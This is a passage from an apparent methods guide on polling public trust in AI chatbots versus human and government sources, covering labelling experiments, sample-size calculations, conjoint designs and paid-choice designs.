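Other experiments compared an AI with a human author. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people rated advice as more credible when they thought it came from a licensed nurse rather than an AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) attributed the same messages about American policy to "an expert AI model" or to a human policy expert, and they changed opinions about as much under either label. Both labels contained the word "expert", but the trust rankings seldom match their labels this carefully when they compare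 "your chatbot" with "elected officials".

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) measured trust in online comments that carried one of four labels or none. Among the 415 people who remembered their label correctly, trust averaged 3.69 for comments labeled as written by a human, 3.34 for a human with AI help, 2.98 for an AI with human help, and 2.88 for an AI. Comments with no label averaged 2.71. The AI label didn't detectably lower trust compared with no label, but the human label raised it. A researcher who compared only the human and AI labels could wrongly conclude that the AI label had lowered trust.

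*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied both the real author and the author named on the label, so some labels were false. The table shows the average trust scores from its laboratory study.

| Real author | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted text written by the language model more than text written by humans, whichever label it carried, and they trusted text labeled as human more, whoever had written it. The real author made a difference of about 0.23 points and the label about 0.13. Poll respondents see only a name, so a poll measures the effect of the label but not that of the text. If the same pattern held for benefits advice, a poll would understate how much people trust a chatbot's answers once they read them.

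An experiment has to keep everything except the label the same. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), some of the 4,927 participants saw AI answers marked as AI, while others saw AI answers in the format of an ordinary Google result, with a statement that no AI had written them. People trusted the AI search less on average. But the layout changed along with the label, so either could have caused the difference.

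Respondents also have to notice the label. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 774 Germans read short texts about nutrition. For about half of them, a note below the text said that ChatGPT had written it. The note didn't change the ratings, but only 41.5% of those shown it noticed it.

König and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2², or about 392 people per group. If the note affected only the 41.5% who noticed it, an effect of 0.2 among them would be 0.2 × 0.415, or 0.083, in the whole group, and detecting that would take about 2,280 people per group. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that labels don't matter. The pollster should ask respondents at the end which two sources they compared.

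### Step 4: Draw a better sample, and a large enough one

A random sample removes most of the bias toward people who like AI. A pollster who can only afford volunteers can weight them to a benchmark of AI use, such as the Pew Research Center (2026) survey of US adults, but only if the pollster copies the benchmark question word for word. The Next Web reports that 51% of adults in Pew's survey didn't use chatbots, so the pollster would have to weight the few non-users in a volunteer sample up to that share.

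For a worldwide study, Gallup's new figures could provide the benchmark that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) lacks. CIP notes that its August participants were mostly urban and digitally engaged, that 67% were under 35, and that the exercise was "not a nationally representative opinion poll".

The size of the sample depends on the smallest gap worth finding. Let b be the share who choose ChatGPT and c the share who choose the advice line. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level, the pollster needs:

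n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 5 points, (b − c)² is 0.0025. If 71% of people take a side, as they did on CIP's fairness question, then n = 7.85 × (0.71 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 2,220.

That figure assumes a simple random sample. Real panels are less precise because some people refuse and the pollster has to weight the rest. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,036 adults and reports a margin of error of 4.1 points, compared with 3.04 for a simple random sample of the same size. Matching that precision would take (4.1 / 3.04)², or about 1.8, times as many people.

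| Share who choose one of the two sources | Simple random sample | Panel with AP-NORC's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,250 | 2,260 |
| 71% | 2,220 | 4,030 |
| 100% | 3,130 | 5,680 |

The required sample shrinks when more people answer "about the same" or "don't know", because a 5-point gap is then a larger share of the answers that pick a side. Even the middle row requires about four times as many people as one round of the Global Dialogues. Even if its roughly 1,100 respondents were a random sample, CIP could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more on its fairness question.

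Differences between wordings are harder to detect than a lead. Each version of a name goes to half the sample, and comparing the two halves quadruples the variance, so a study just large enough to detect a 5-point lead can detect a change in that lead only if it is about 10 points or more. Such a study could detect effects as large as the 16 to 18 points that Tom W. Smith estimated for some institutions' names in the 1991 General Social Survey, but it would miss many smaller ones.

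### Step 5: Make the choice count

So far respondents have only given opinions, and the ranking can reverse when they are asked about handing over a decision. In a post on its August round, the Collective Intelligence Project reported how people would most like community decisions handled. Of the respondents, 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, 8.4% chose a human who does so, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

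Only 3.7% of respondents wanted an AI to decide for them, though 40% think an AI would be fairer. Few wanted a human to decide for them either, so the low figure mostly reflects unwillingness to give up the decision rather than rejection of AI. Of the 12% who would give it up, about seven in ten preferred a human, whereas 56% of those who took a side on the fairness question preferred the AI. The two questions differ in subject as well as form, and 12% of a volunteer sample is a small group, but the 4.7-point lead for the human is larger than its margin of error of about 2 points.

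AI did better as an assistant. For help with decisions on local services, 46.7% chose an AI and 35.8% a human, and for spending local taxes the figures were 47.8% and 28.0%. A pollster who asks whom people trust, without saying whether the source advises or decides, could find either AI or humans ahead.

Doubts about accuracy don't fully explain the reluctance to let an AI decide. When CIP asked participants to suppose that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence. They may want someone they can appeal to, or a decision-maker who has to live under the same rules.

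Conjoint experiments can separate such reasons. Respondents choose between two invented options whose features the researcher varies at random, and a feature's effect is the average change in how often people choose an option that has it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between two hiring processes from an applicant's point of view. In each process, the AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or made suggestions to a human who decided.

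The processes also differed in how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants. They varied, too, in whether they included a meaningful explanation, an independent audit for bias, a human evaluation from the start or a human review after a rejection. With this design, a researcher can check whether people who want a human in charge mainly want fewer mistakes or a right of appeal. But AI plays some part in all three processes, so the design can't compare an AI with a human working alone. A version for benefit claims should add an official who decides without AI.

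*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) varied what people read about the use of AI for welfare, taxes and bail. Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust in government compared with reading that humans did the work, but it reduced people's sense of control. Both fell when the text added that officials might come to depend on the AI, or that people might be unable to contest or understand its decisions. Because background text can shift answers this much, the pollster should describe ChatGPT and the agency at equal length.

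Respondents still have nothing at stake in these answers. To attach money to the choice, the pollster asks ChatGPT and the advice line every benefit question before the survey, and a benefits lawyer works out the right answers. Respondents then choose a source without seeing its answer, and earn $2 if that answer was right.

Respondents can also pay to have the lawyer's answer used instead. Someone who thinks the source is right with probability p expects to earn 2p dollars without the lawyer's answer and is sure of 2 − c dollars with it, where c is the price. Paying is worthwhile if p is below 1 − c/2, so a respondent who pays 40 cents puts the source's accuracy below 80%. Varying the price at random shows how these beliefs are distributed across the public. Anyone who rates ChatGPT as highly trustworthy but pays 40 cents to replace its answer has a doubt that the rating did not capture.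 The calculation assumes that people care only about their expected earnings, which is reasonable for such small sums.

Several experiments have used parts of this step. Each makes a point that the pollster's design should take into account:

- *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) shows that money changes reliance. With money at stake, people requested AI advice much less often and answered "I don't know" more often. The stakes also raised the share of correct answers among people who had AI advice. Polls without stakes may therefore overstate how readily people would use a chatbot when a mistake costs them something.
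- In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the donations came out of a £97 lottery prize. People rated the AI advisers 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human ones, but gave £25.80 on average after AI advice, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, differences that could be due to chance.
- *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) had people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and write instructions for an AI agent, which later made similar choices for them that could determine their bonus. The same set-up could let respondents hand a benefit question to either an agent or an official.

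The donation experiment doesn't prove that trust has no effect on behaviour. When the advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so people who followed the advice would have given about the same either way. To test whether trust affects reliance, the pollster needs some questions on which ChatGPT and the advice line disagree.

The chatbot's advice also depended on the conversation. When asked outright how to divide the prize, the same model allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The pollster should therefore collect ChatGPT's answers from conversations with real claimants, since asking it directly may produce an answer that no claimant would get.

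None of these experiments has people choose between a chatbot and a public official with money at stake.

### Cost, small stakes and old polls

Pollsters can add the paired question to an existing survey as a single item. Those who only want to detect a 10-point lead need about 1,000 people on a panel like AP-NORC's, which is the size of an ordinary poll. They will object that the full design is too expensive for a regular survey. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an online experiment with performance bonuses, pay ranged from £11.40 to £13.80 an hour. At the higher rate, a ten-minute study with 4,030 volunteers would cost about £9,300 before the platform's fees, and a random panel would cost much more. The full design is worth its cost every few years, to check what the cheaper surveys are measuring.

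A $2 bonus is also nothing like losing a pension. Offering larger bonuses to fewer people would help, and paying one respondent in ten $20 costs no more than paying everyone $2. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, paid Korean participants a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won (about $20). Riskier portfolios produced more variable bonuses, just as they would produce more variable returns in a real pension. A pollster could also recruit people who are about to claim benefits, give them access to both sources, and record which one they use and whether they claim the right amount.

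Even then, the bonus would measure only how accurate people expect a source to be, not whether they think the agency means well or would misuse their records. Conjoint questions about who decides and who can appeal measure those beliefs better, though they involve no money.

The loss of comparability is harder to avoid. Surveys have asked broad questions about institutions for decades, such as whether people trust the government to do what is right, and a question about one agency's advice line can't extend those series. *Measuring trust in social surveys* says that questions often have to stay simple to produce comparable answers. It concludes that "we cannot solve" such trade-offs "but can make more informed design choices."

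Pollsters can ask half the sample the long-running question about trust in government before the new questions, which compare a government agency with ChatGPT, and the other half after them. They can then extend the old series with the first half, whose answers the new questions can't have affected, and use everyone's answers to see how general trust in government relates to choosing the agency over ChatGPT. Using half the sample to extend the series widens its margin of error by about 40%. There is no such series for chatbots yet, so pollsters can ask about a specific task without interrupting one.
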